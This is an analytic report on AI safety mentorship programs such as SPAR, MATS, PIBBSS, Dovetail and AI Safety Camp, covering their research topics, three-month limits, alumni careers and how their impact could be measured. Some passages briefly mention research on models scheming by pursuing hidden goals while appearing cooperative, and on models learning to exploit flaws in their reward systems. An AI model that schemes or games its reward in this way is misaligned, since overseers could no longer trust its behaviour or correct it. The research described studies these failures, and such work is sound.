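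Rerunning published experiments would fit the hours of a part-time program. If Roe's estimate is right, even a SPAR mentee who works five hours a week could check two papers in a round. The first step is clear, and the result is useful whether or not the original finding holds up. But Second Look Research says that the most capable researchers tend to have other priorities and that rerunning experiments is unlikely to lead to a full publication. The low chance of publication also gives mentees a reason to prefer new experiments if they need something to show an employer.

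Second Look Research now wants to rerun selected experiments whenever a new model comes out, which would cost up to about $5,000 per paper in most cases. Some experiments won't work when rerun, because newer models' training data includes the original paper and the models may recognize the test. For autumn 2026, it planned a pilot with one part-time undergraduate and a small computing budget.

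## Programs designed for theory and less common approaches

Three short programs with different mentors and goals make it possible to check whether a three-month limit is enough to push researchers toward quick experiments. If it is, it should do so in every short program. Dovetail, a small research group, runs a fellowship in agent foundations, a branch of alignment theory. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers from other disciplines. AI Safety Camp lets project leads bring their own agendas.

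### Dovetail's first fellows

Alex Altair started the Dovetail fellowship in fall 2024, after leading a similar project at AI Safety Camp. He accepted three of the fourteen applicants and added a fourth fellow from the camp project. Dovetail paid them $25 an hour from a $60,000 grant and let them decide how much to work.

By mid-February, the four fellows had worked about 1,000 hours, or 250 each, close to the most that a SPAR mentee works in a round. They had written four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. The group's posts, collected in *Our Writings*, include a proof that extends a classic theorem about regulators (systems that keep something else stable) to a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment.

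Altair explained that there were no papers because no results were worth publishing yet. Getting the fellows up to speed had taken about three months, as it had at the camp. Altair had seen papers come out of AI Safety Camp and PIBBSS, but thought most came from projects built around experiments. Such a team can train a small model, run an experiment and analyze it within three months, and often has a coherent paper even if the results are surprising. Other projects were led by someone like a professor with a lab, who had enough research under way to hand out small pieces of it.

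Altair also took some of the blame, knowing of people who had reached similar results in three months. Writing good explanations took time away from research. Each fellow had picked a different project, so they collaborated less, and Altair could not keep up with all four. By Altair's own account, three years of research had not yet produced a result. The first round's results therefore come from newcomers doing theory under a fairly new mentor, and a more experienced theorist might have got more out of the same hours.

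Dovetail extended that fellowship by four months. It then won a grant from ARIA, a British government research funder, and changed the format to ten-week fellowships, full-time or half-time, with the possibility of staying for a year (Dovetail, 2025). All the research would be mathematical, using fields such as probability, information theory and dynamical systems. The group estimated that people needed about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the ideas related to its research problems. It said results seemed to take more than ten weeks, but it still asked for a write-up at the end.

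Six weeks of half-time preparation is roughly 120 hours. A SPAR mentee who works ten hours a week has 130 hours in total, so a newcomer to agent foundations could spend nearly the whole round preparing.

### A theory paper in about three months

Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow in the next round, was much faster than Dovetail expected, starting in November 2025 and having a paper by February 4. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended a theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents that can achieve many different goals almost as reliably as possible. An observer who watches which goals such an agent chooses can work out approximately how its environment behaves.

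Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability p, which the observer doesn't know. The observer offers the robot a choice between two goals:

- push the door n times and have it open at most k times;
- push the door n times and have it open more than k times.

The robot has to commit to one of them with its first action. If it is good at achieving goals, it will choose the likelier one. With n = 100 and p = 0.3, it should choose "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 50. Its choice switches when k is about n × p, which is 30 here. The observer can find the switching point by asking about different values of k, then divide by n to estimate p. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of pushes, n, roughly halves it.

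Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and sees the full state of its environment. Cifuentes removed both assumptions. An agent that acts partly at random may sometimes choose the less likely goal. But if it always achieves more than half of the best possible success rate, it must still favor the more likely goal whenever the gap is large enough. The observer can therefore look for the point where its preference changes. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals. The number required grows exponentially with n, rather than doubly exponentially as in the original theorem.

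The project was well defined from the start. Dovetail's advertisement had suggested adapting the same theorem to a more plausible set of goals. Cifuentes had a published proof to modify and knew which assumptions to remove, much as a finetuning team can start from published code and change the dataset. The result has already been of some use to others, since *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate the environments of AI agents, cites it.

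Theory can therefore fit into a short program if someone has already narrowed the problem. In much of agent foundations, researchers are still looking for the right definitions, and there Altair's pessimism about three months seems justified. Fellows in Cifuentes's round also still spent some of their time explaining existing work, and the closing talks included an introduction to computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of patterns in random processes.

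### How PIBBSS moved toward language models

PIBBSS began with the idea that people who study brains, ecosystems or economies know things about intelligent behavior that machine learning researchers don't. Its first fellowship, in 2022, lasted 12 weeks and had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and four from physics and complex systems. The rest included biologists and economists. Before the program began, the fellows took part in a six-week reading group on AI risk, so they did in advance some of the preparation that took up so much of Dovetail's time.

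PIBBSS grouped its mentors' interests into six areas, from understanding minds to social and economic coordination. One fellow studied how brains shape their own rewards, and another studied how well people could resist manipulation by future AI systems. The organizers thought 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress, but too little of it had reached other people by the end of the program. They suspected academic incentives were partly responsible. Some fellows aimed for something like a paper when a forum post would have been faster, which delayed feedback from other researchers.

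By 2024, the fellowship looked different. PIBBSS lists 12 fellows' projects from that summer, which fall into four groups by their descriptions:

- Six concerned language models. Aron Vallinder, for example, studied whether cooperation can evolve among them as it does in human cultures.
- Four were mainly mathematical or conceptual, including Magdalena Wache's work on how causes at different levels of detail relate to each other.
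- One examined random noise in the training of neural networks.
- One was a journalist's background research.

None of the descriptions mentions finetuning. The fellows worked on language models but often brought questions or methods from their own fields. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied features extracted from a model's internal activity and found that they did not occur independently. One mentor called some interpretability work from that summer "a 70th percentile paper" in its field.

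PIBBSS reported more publication-ready work in 2024 than in 2023, and more projects that engaged with current machine learning systems. The shift toward current systems may not explain the increase in publication-ready work, because the 2024 fellows were also more senior on average, worked from a shared office in London and had a dedicated program director. Any of these could have helped them finish more.

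The organizers had deliberately moved toward more concrete research. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until June 2024, explained why in the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a post by Ryan Kidd of MATS. After two years, Ammann was not entirely happy with the program's research output. Ammann had seen many appealing theories lead nowhere because, without experiments, the people working on them couldn't tell which direction to take or whether they were making progress. Ammann thought the solution was to keep doing ambitious theory but look for ways to test it.

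Ammann wanted about 10% to 15% of the fellows to do empirical machine learning and would have started to worry above 20%. Half of the 2024 projects concerned language models, which seems well above that range, but some of these were conceptual. Euan McLean, for instance, worked on how one might look for consciousness in a language model.

Lucas Teixeira, the research director at the time, went further and favored quick feedback from today's deep learning systems. Adam Scholl, another researcher, doubted that important new theories usually arise this way. Scholl found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying their work depended on immediate feedback from the systems of their day, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. Teixeira said yes, and thought Carnot and Shannon had very likely benefited from the practical technology around them. Both accepted that experience of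 the real world matters to theorists. They differed more on how soon theorists need it, which is the question that matters for a three-month program.

### Kidd's case for PIBBSS

Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024, largely because it supported speculative basic research that other institutions neglected. Kidd thought some of this research was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if more conventional approaches to alignment failed. Kidd still considered MATS's mix of research the better strategy overall.

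Kidd also thought MATS was far from ideal for training Connectors, the researchers who link theory to experiments. Connectors often take years to develop, and Kidd thought the ideal program for them would last 12 to 24 months. MATS lasted ten weeks, plus an optional extension that was four months long at the time. MATS also chose people for their fit with established mentors rather than for their original ideas, and it taught scientific and engineering skills more than how to come up with research directions.

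The argument about length also applies to PIBBSS, whose fellowship is only about two weeks longer than a ten-week MATS program. It is a better argument for the affiliate program, which PIBBSS started in January 2024 to support researchers for longer. Kidd's point about selection does distinguish PIBBSS from MATS, because PIBBSS looks for people with unusual backgrounds and has asked applicants for research proposals.

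Kidd's main worry was that PIBBSS might be turning toward mainstream interpretability. That could make it easier to fund, but Kidd thought it would be a mistake because the field needed a place for "weird ideas". A mentor who worked on interpretability at PIBBSS disagreed, arguing that the program was likely to accept people who might not get into MATS, and that these people could bring new ideas to interpretability too. The mentor suggested that 10% to 20% of fellows should do empirical work, about half of it interpretability.

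Funding may also have limited how unusual PIBBSS could be. Kidd wrote that the main funders of technical AI safety had turned toward applied research, and admitted to not really knowing how to evaluate speculative work. A program that depends on such funders has a reason to choose projects they can judge, even if its organizers would prefer others.

### AI Safety Camp's wider range

AI Safety Camp offered 32 projects for January to April 2025 and 27 for the same months of 2026. The counts below are based on the project descriptions and use the same categories as the counts for SPAR's spring 2026 list, except that governance also includes campaigning.

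| Subject | AI Safety Camp 2025 | AI Safety Camp 2026 | SPAR spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 6 (19%) | 3 (11%) | 3 (2%) |
| Other technical alignment | 17 (53%) | 10 (37%) | 67 (49%) |
| Governance, strategy and campaigning | 5 (16%) | 11 (41%) | 35 (26%) |
| Security and biosecurity | 2 (6%) | 0 | 27 (20%) |
| Welfare, philosophy and AI's effects on people | 2 (6%) | 2 (7%) | 5 (4%) |
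| No description | 0 | 1 (4%) | 0 |

*Percentages may not add up because of rounding.*

The camp hosts some projects that would be unusual in most research programs. In 2025, one team planned to write a growth strategy for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of dangerous AI, and another planned to make video advertisements for a campaign to stop AI altogether. Masaharu Mizumoto wanted to build an "ideally virtuous" AI, and Claire Short proposed using recordings of human brain activity to steer a language model. SPAR covers biosecurity, which the camp does not, so each program includes topics that the other lacks.

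Theory makes up a much larger share of the camp's projects, but the category is broad. It includes Remmelt Ellen's project to prove that people could not contain fully autonomous AI, and Will Petillo's essay on whether to think of language models as simulators. The camp put only three of its 2025 projects, or 9%, under agent foundations, which is still about four times SPAR's share of theory.

In absolute numbers, though, SPAR offered as many theory projects as the camp had in agent foundations. Theory is a smaller share at SPAR because SPAR has more than four times as many projects overall. Few people may be available to lead such work, and some of the same people take part in several programs. Dalcy Ku was a Dovetail fellow and also joined a camp team on factored space models, the framework that Wache worked on at PIBBSS. Paul Rapoport, who offered one of SPAR's three theory projects, had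 been on another of the camp's agent foundations teams a year earlier.

That team worked with Abram Demski on when an agent can trust a modified version of itself. Demski gave weekly talks, met each participant individually almost every week and had them help revise a paper. According to AI Safety Camp (2025), two of the four participants, including Rapoport, became coauthors. This fits Altair's second explanation for papers from short programs. Demski already had a research agenda and a draft, so the participants could contribute without finding a result of their own.

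Two camp teams also took different approaches to soft optimization, which means keeping an AI from pursuing its goal too hard. One proposed method, quantilization, has the AI pick at random from its better options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. In 2023, a team led by Jeremy Gillen set out to study variations on this method. AI Safety Camp (2023) reports that the team spent most of its time on the foundations and philosophy of agents and on toy examples.

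Benjamin Kolb, a member of that team, returned in 2025 to lead an experimental project. His team tested practical versions of quantilization in two settings, one of them with language models. In both settings, these versions did better than a common method that penalizes an AI for straying too far from its usual behavior. The camp lasted about three months both times, so the deadline doesn't explain why the teams took different approaches, but it did affect what each could show at the end. The later team had a clear comparison between methods, though Kolb may have needed the earlier discussions to know what to test.

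Projects can also change direction after the list comes out. Sohaib Imran had proposed to train language models on descriptions of flaws in their reward systems and see whether the models learned to exploit those flaws. The team instead ran a behavioral evaluation, with no further training, that tested whether existing models update their beliefs consistently when they get new evidence.

### Separating time, mentors and goals

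PIBBSS is the clearest case in which time can't be the whole explanation. Its fellowship lasted 12 weeks in 2022 and three months in 2024, yet its projects moved toward current AI systems. Changes in the organizers' views and in the people they admitted are more likely causes, perhaps along with funders' preferences. The camp's non-theory technical projects likewise fell from 53% to 37% of its list in one year, though the camp's length didn't change. With about 30 projects, however, a few project leads can shift these percentages considerably.

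Time is still a constraint, mainly because participants need weeks before they can contribute. This affected Dovetail's first fellows and a 2023 camp team that studied AI designs meant to be interpretable from the start. The team thought the approach was promising, but that the main obstacle was how long it takes to do rigorously. Cifuentes and Demski's team avoided much of the problem by starting from a finished theorem and a draft paper. The supply of mentors is therefore especially important for a program like SPAR, because mentors are the people who can prepare such starting points.

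A program's goals do not determine its methods either. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* offers eight weeks of full-time research on "neglected approaches" to alignment, but it looks for people with a strong machine learning background and pays for computing. Every team works toward a forum post, and a paper if the research supports one. A fellowship like this may well broaden the range of ideas that people test without making theoretical work more common.

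SPAR's own theory projects would be a more direct test, because their teams had the same three months as the others on the list. The outcomes of the three projects from spring 2026 are unclear. Even if they were known, they would be hard to interpret, because Joar Skalse offered two of the projects and any success might be due more to Skalse than to the format.

The other comparisons have the same weakness. Dovetail paid four people by the hour, PIBBSS took mostly experienced academics, and the camp expects ten hours a week from people who may be new to research. Each program also attracts applicants who already like its kind of work. The programs are too few and differ in too many ways to show how much of SPAR's emphasis on experiments comes from each cause.

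A better test would keep the mentor and topic the same and change only the length. Dovetail, which advertised another ten-week round in April 2026 (Oxford Mathematics, 2026), comes closest because some of its fellows stay for up to a year after their first ten weeks. But Dovetail decides whom to keep partly by how well the first weeks went, so if those fellows go on to prove more theorems, part of the difference will be due to selection rather than the extra time.

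## Where alumni go and who becomes a mentor

Most people leave a mentored program after about three months, though some of Dovetail's fellows stay for up to a year. Alumni who later found an organization or supervise newcomers can influence alignment research long after their projects end. Most of the evidence about alumni comes from the programs themselves, which have an interest in showing good results.

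### Surveys of MATS alumni

In the first half of 2024, MATS, the full-time program, surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023, and 72 people replied (46%). Of these respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. One worked on AI capabilities, as did two others who replied too late to be counted. Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post.

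People who have left the field are probably less likely to answer such a survey. If none of the roughly 85 alumni who didn't reply worked on alignment, the share working on it would be 36%, and if none of them had published, the share who had published would be 31%. Some respondents had only a loose connection to the field. One was a postdoc on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found working on short-term grants too stressful.

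Fellows probably pick up methods from each other as well as from mentors. Mentorship was a large part of MATS's value for 72% of respondents, but 82% said the same of their peers, and 63% met a research collaborator. One respondent said the most valuable part was absorbing how experienced researchers see the field, which gave them the picture of the transformer architecture they still use in their research.

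MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. According to MATS (2026), an unsigned working analysis, successful alumni were more likely to respond. Its employment figures also look wrong, since they put 94% of the most recent group at an AI safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company. The answers about how MATS had helped are more believable. Alumni mentioned better skills most often (32 times), followed by a stronger resume (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21).

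By mid-2026, MATS was reporting that 80% of those who finished before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security and that 10% had co-founded AI safety startups that were still active. The 80% may come from a search MATS described two years earlier, when it said it was looking up where each former participant worked because survey data were incomplete. Kidd also gave the 10% figure for alumni who had founded "AI safety orgs or teams", which is easier than co-founding a startup that survives.

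### AI Safety Camp and SPAR

The most detailed study of a part-time program is Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp, which the camp's organizers commissioned. Arb's directors once took part in the camp and have friends in its community. According to Arb, the researcher who led the study worked independently, but the directors and the organizers could comment before publication.

Arb looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which ran online. It found 21 who had no publications before the camp and at least one on AI afterward, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. After Arb excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, eight remained, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly moved into AI safety after the camp. It concluded that 5% to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined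 the field.

The estimate rests on only eight people, so by the usual statistical formula, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 15% through chance alone. In Arb's survey, four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate among the 249 people in question would be only 1.6%.

To get a cost per new researcher, Arb divided the cost of a camp for 100 people by the number it was likely to convert. It assumed that a camp cost between $60,000 and $300,000:

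- A $60,000 camp that converts five people costs $12,000 for each of them.
- A $300,000 camp that converts ten costs $30,000 each.
- The most optimistic and pessimistic combinations give $6,000 and $60,000.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals, paid an average of $53,000 a year to people learning new skills for AI safety. The camp looks cheap by comparison, but it usually reaches people earlier in their careers, and someone may need its help first and a grant later. Arb couldn't judge how good the new researchers' work was. It gave its own co-founder, Gavin Leech, as one example of a typical researcher produced by the camp.

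The same calculation would be less useful for MATS. In a reply to Arb, Kidd explained that MATS focuses more on speeding up researchers than on bringing new people into the field, because producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors.

The nearest equivalent for SPAR is Kairos's count of about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after a Kairos program. Kairos used an AI agent to find out what past participants were doing, then checked each result by hand and kept only employers it considered committed to AI safety. It calls the number conservative.

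The count covers Pathfinder and other programs as well as SPAR, and a placement rate can't be calculated from it without the number of past participants. SPAR alone planned for more than 200 mentees in fall 2025, so 80 people are probably a small minority of everyone who has taken part, although many of the others may still be students. Kairos also believes its programs were the main reason for a large fraction of these careers, which is harder to establish than where people work.

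All these figures count a safety job as a good outcome, regardless of the employer. One reader of Kairos's announcement worried that safety work can help AI companies move faster, and wanted programs to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making things worse. A university group organizer replied that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so training one safety researcher would be worthwhile even if it meant accidentally training one capabilities researcher too. The organizer thought Kairos's real ratio was much better. The first reader was not persuaded, because the two kinds of work might also advance each other. MATS's 2024 survey is too coarse to resolve the disagreement, because most respondents on AI companies' safety teams put themselves in the same category as people at nonprofits.

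### Organizations that alumni founded

Founders can do more than individual researchers to establish a topic, because they hire others to work on it and their staff can supervise newcomers. MATS says its alumni helped found Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs, among others. The first three have added quite different kinds of research to the field.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Kidd, names Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, among the alumni. Four projects on SPAR's spring 2026 list have a mentor from Apollo. In one, Mia Hopman proposes to measure how likely a model is to produce a scheming answer, because tests that only classify its behavior may miss a gradual increase. Two of the others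 are about policy.

The alumnus Jesse Hoogland works at Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside a neural network during training. It uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. Simplex also takes a mathematical approach. When researchers train a small model on sequences from a process with hidden states, the model's internal activity forms a geometric pattern that encodes how likely each state is. Xavier Poncini of Simplex offered a SPAR project on whether prompts alone can produce such patterns in large language models.

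Timaeus and Simplex are good evidence that alumni don't just run more of the most common kinds of experiment. But both are successes that MATS chooses to name, so they don't show what a typical founder does.

According to Arb, AI Safety Camp's organizers also count two Apollo founders and four Apollo employees among their former participants. One respondent to the MATS survey wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Both programs may have been important, but adding up their lists of successes would count Apollo twice.

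Alumni who want to found an organization also depend on a small group of established researchers. Kidd told Haimes that MATS alumni have done well as founders partly because top researchers give them references and often advise them on strategy. Large funders then typically provide three to six months of initial funding. Kidd said that MATS built its mentor selection committee from the experts Coefficient Giving consulted, or would consult, about grants, but that MATS does not ask Coefficient Giving which mentors to take. Even so, the same people may influence who gets to mentor, whose reference matters and which new organizations get funded. A founder whose approach they can't judge would have a harder time, though the mathematics at Timaeus and Simplex was evidently not too unusual for them to judge.

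### From mentee to mentor

Programs can also keep research on the same topics. A mentee learns a method on someone else's project and later offers a project as a mentor. The easiest project to offer uses the code and open questions they already know, so the next group of mentees may learn the same method.

At MATS, a mentee can become a mentor by the next round. On *Team Shard*'s recruiting page, Alex Turner and Alex Cloud report that Cloud was Turner's mentee in the sixth program, in summer 2024, and a co-mentor from the start of the seventh. As a mentee, Cloud worked on training a network so that a given ability ends up in a chosen part of it, where researchers can remove it. Mentees in the seventh program also worked on removing abilities, but by training a new model to imitate one that had already unlearned something. Cloud went on to Anthropic and was lead author of the paper on models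 that pass on a preference for owls.

Ariana Azarbal's path from mentee to mentor was more direct. As a mentee of Turner and Cloud in summer 2025, Azarbal worked on recontextualization, a technique related to inoculation prompting. Researchers generate a model's answers under instructions that discourage bad behavior, then train the model on those answers as if the instructions had allowed the behavior. By December, Azarbal was one of four mentors offering a SPAR project on applying and improving the technique.

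That is about as fast as Kairos would expect. It now estimates that its most promising participants (for SPAR, roughly the top tenth of mentees) start to have an impact within five to nine months, down from one to three years when it began, mainly because people feel more urgency and leave jobs or degrees sooner. A mentee who finishes in May could be applying as a mentor in November.

The affiliations on SPAR's spring 2026 list give a rough idea of how common this is.

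| Program among the mentors' stated affiliations | Projects | Share of all 137 |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 11 | 8% |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 6 | 4% |
| **Either of these** | **16** | **12%** |
| ERA | 3 | 2% |
| LASR Labs | 1 | 1% |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | 1 | 1% |
| **Any of the five** | **21** | **15%** |

*One project lists both MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program.*

The last five projects are weaker evidence because some of their mentors may be staff rather than former participants. Of the 16 projects in the stronger group, 13 are about technical alignment and none are about governance. A current or former fellow therefore openly leads or co-leads almost a fifth of SPAR's technical projects.

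These 13 projects use a similar mix of methods to the rest of the technical list. Interpretability and behavioral evaluation are each the main method in about four projects, three use finetuning, and none are theoretical. So mentors from full-time programs don't seem to be shifting SPAR toward finetuning, though with so few projects, a difference of one or two would be easy to miss.

The count is almost certainly too low, because many alumni list only their current employer. Paul Rapoport, for instance, had been on an AI Safety Camp team a year earlier but is listed under two other organizations. No mentor gives SPAR as an affiliation, so the list can't show how many former SPAR mentees have returned as mentors. Matching the names of past mentees with those of later mentors would give a more accurate count.

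A topic can also continue when its mentors stay on and recruit new teams to follow up their earlier projects, as Georg Lange did, and as Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri did together.

The field needs alumni to become mentors, whatever the effect on the range of topics. In Teichman's 23 interviews for MATS, the main obstacle for technical organizations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Some had money to hire but nobody to train new hires. New mentors only partly relieve this shortage. In the 2024 alumni survey, the mentors who provided the least value were generally those with very little time or less mentoring experience. SPAR's newer mentors may well have both problems, which is a good reason for Kairos to hire research managers to support them.

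### Too many researchers, too few generalists

The same path from mentee to researcher to mentor may draw people away from other work that the field needs. Kairos and Constellation describe a familiar route for researchers, from an introductory course through ARENA, SPAR and MATS to a junior research job. They argue that nothing comparable exists for generalists, such as program managers, recruiters, grantmakers and founders. Ambitious newcomers therefore take research fellowships, the recognized way in, even when research doesn't suit them.

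One projection for 2026 was 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows and only about 300 people in seven programs for other roles. But researchers already outnumber people in other roles by a similar ratio, a few thousand to a few hundred. The imbalance among trainees would be a problem only if the field already had too few generalists, so the argument depends on whether organizations struggle to hire them.

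The evidence there comes from the two organizations' experience and about 30 conversations with senior leaders. The organizations report that an ad for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while an ad for a non-research job may attract hundreds of applicants but at most five who meet the core requirements. Those requirements include strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety, which people without a research fellowship have few ways to demonstrate. Part of the shortage may therefore come from how employers define a qualified applicant.

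Kairos and Constellation accept that finance, legal and personnel jobs can go to experienced professionals from outside the field, but they think a program manager needs to know the field well enough to notice opportunities that an outsider would miss. They claim that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they matter more. But they do think that additional researchers are becoming less valuable, especially outside the top tenth, and that AI may automate research before most other work.

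The growing demand for Amplifiers reported in MATS's interviews, especially in governance, supports part of this. But technical organizations most lacked senior researchers, whom a course for generalists would not produce. These organizations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. Experienced engineers benefit more from AI tools because they notice badly designed code, which junior engineers often accept.

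Research programs can also produce generalists. Kidd has a doctorate in physics, took part in the first MATS pilot and then became one of MATS's directors. In the interview with Haimes, he compared Amplifiers to technical program managers. Some research experience is useful for that kind of job, and teaching a researcher to manage may be easier than teaching a manager enough machine learning to set priorities. However, Kairos and Constellation say that fellows rarely move into generalist roles.

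Both Kairos and MATS have changed their programs in response. Kairos and Constellation created the Generator Residency, a three-month program for 15 to 30 people that first ran from June to August 2026. Residents pitch and carry out a project such as a conference, a recruiting system for small organizations or a fund for researchers' computing costs. The organizers hoped to find jobs within 12 months for most residents who wanted them, so the result won't be clear until summer 2027. MATS added a Founding & Field-Building track for autumn 2026, aimed at "entrepreneurial generalists" who want to start new AI safety projects.

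Kairos also plans to open an incubator in early 2027, mainly to help founders of non-technical projects. Its new database, Talent Commons, will let organizations share information about participants and job applicants who consent. This could help employers find SPAR mentees whose mentors are little known. Kairos hopes to use the database to track what happens to participants after different programs, which would make it easier to spot when two programs count the same person.

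## Whether the programs change research or only select people

Alumni may keep working on their mentors' topics because they already liked those topics before the program. Someone who applies to a finetuning project can probably already finetune a model and wants to do more of it. The field's interests also change while people are in a program, so a mentee who studied emergent misalignment at SPAR might have started studying it anyway, as many people outside SPAR did.

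A program's counterfactual effect is the difference between what its participants did and what the same people would have done without it. Nobody can observe the second part, so researchers have to use other people as a stand-in. A simple comparison then mixes two things:

difference between the groups = counterfactual effect + selection effect

Suppose half of former mentees' papers use finetuning, compared with 20% of other newcomers' papers. If 45% of the mentees' papers would have used finetuning without the program, the program accounts for 5 points of the 30-point gap and selection accounts for the other 25.

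To know whether a program changes the direction of research, one would have to answer three separate questions:

- Would this person have entered the field anyway?
- Would someone else have filled their place, or the job they got later?
- Would they have chosen another topic?

A program can change who enters the field without changing what research gets done, or the reverse. It might bring in a physicist who had never considered AI safety, who then takes a job that five other applicants could have done equally well. Or it might admit someone who was certain to enter the field and move them from theory to interpretability. Placement figures like those from MATS and AI Safety Camp are mostly evidence about entry.

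At SPAR, applicants are easy to replace. If a mentee turned down a popular project, the mentor would almost certainly find someone else to do the same research. So during a round, what gets studied depends much more on which projects mentors offer than on which mentees they choose. Mentees' preferences matter more afterward, when they choose their own projects.

### What the programs have measured

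In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited the public evidence from 17 programs, including SPAR, AI Safety Camp, MATS, PIBBSS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. Thomas-Walters used AI to find the programs' claims and then checked every figure against the original page.

| What the program published | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
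| Outcome measures chosen before a round began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method alongside its main figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

The audit covers careers but not research topics. Even on careers, the programs that mention a counterfactual get it by asking participants. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, but "possibly" is a weaker claim than "probably". In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspected that people this motivated would have entered alignment research anyway. That is plausible, though someone willing to work unpaid with a MATS mentor might not have found a comparable mentor elsewhere.

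One alumnus, Jesse Hoogland, thought that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have come about without MATS, but more than a year later. If so, MATS affected the timing of this kind of research more than whether it happened.

Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly aims to speed up careers. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters answered that speed might be easier to study than entry into the field, since the time to someone's first job there can be observed for both admitted and rejected applicants.

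Kidd also said that the most important results, such as new organizations, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed evaluations of MATS but never published them, so outsiders can't tell whether any had a comparison group. Kidd suspected that AI Safety Camp commissioned its outside assessment because its fundraising was going badly, and that richer programs had less reason to commission one. This would explain why, in the audit, the programs with the most money often shared the fewest details.

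Because mentors choose the fellows, Kidd did not want to admit people by lottery. But Thomas-Walters had proposed looking back at past rounds, which would not affect admissions.

ML4Good, which trains newcomers to AI safety, reacted by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate, an estimate for non-respondents, and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good had chosen the measures before surveying alumni. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good planned to add one for its next cohort.

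One commenter pointed out that selection can be useful in itself, because it saves employers the work of finding good candidates. Selection could also affect which methods the field uses. If employers trust mentors' choices, mentors who prefer strong coders influence hiring even if the program teaches those coders nothing.

To find out whether someone else would have filled an alumnus's job, Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers who else was in the final set and what they would have done without the person they hired. The closest evidence Thomas-Walters found came from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, which counted 15 hires of people the employer was not otherwise considering. A junior hire is probably more likely than a senior one to take a job that someone similar would have filled, because the field, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also concludes, is short of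 senior researchers rather than junior ones.

### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposed a method called regression discontinuity, which Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced in 1960, according to *The Local Randomization Framework for Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018). It is one of the most credible ways to estimate an effect without an experiment, in the view of *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023). It requires a score for each applicant, a cutoff, and a rule that admits people above the cutoff and rejects those below it. The basic equation is:

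Y = a + tD + f(score − cutoff) + error

Y is the outcome, for example whether someone works on AI safety 18 months after the decision. D is 1 for people who got in and 0 for those who didn't. The function f describes how the outcome changes smoothly with the score, since stronger applicants tend to do better with or without the program. It equals zero at the cutoff, so a is the expected outcome for someone who only just missed. The jump at the cutoff, t, is the estimate of the program's effect.

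In a hypothetical program with an admission cutoff of 70 points, 40% of applicants just below the cutoff and 52% of those just above it end up working on AI safety, so the estimated effect is 12 percentage points. Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected might give 35 percentage points, much of it because the admitted group was stronger from the start.

The method works only if near-miss applicants closely resemble those who barely got in. Some evidence suggests that small differences in ratings mean little in this field. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, an anonymous senior researcher compares how promising 60 junior people seemed at a first meeting with how promising they seemed later. On a ten-point scale, the average rating rose by only 0.05, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large when most ratings lie between 5 and 8. The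 two people with the highest later ratings had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher guessed the original ratings from memory, and some people may really have improved or fallen behind.

Applications to MATS also predict performance poorly. MATS's unsigned working analysis, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, covers three rounds with 55 to 67 fellows each. Application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Those figures cover only people who got in, so they probably understate how well applications distinguish strong from weak candidates in the whole pool. Near a cutoff, however, applications are similar, and chance could easily decide who gets in.

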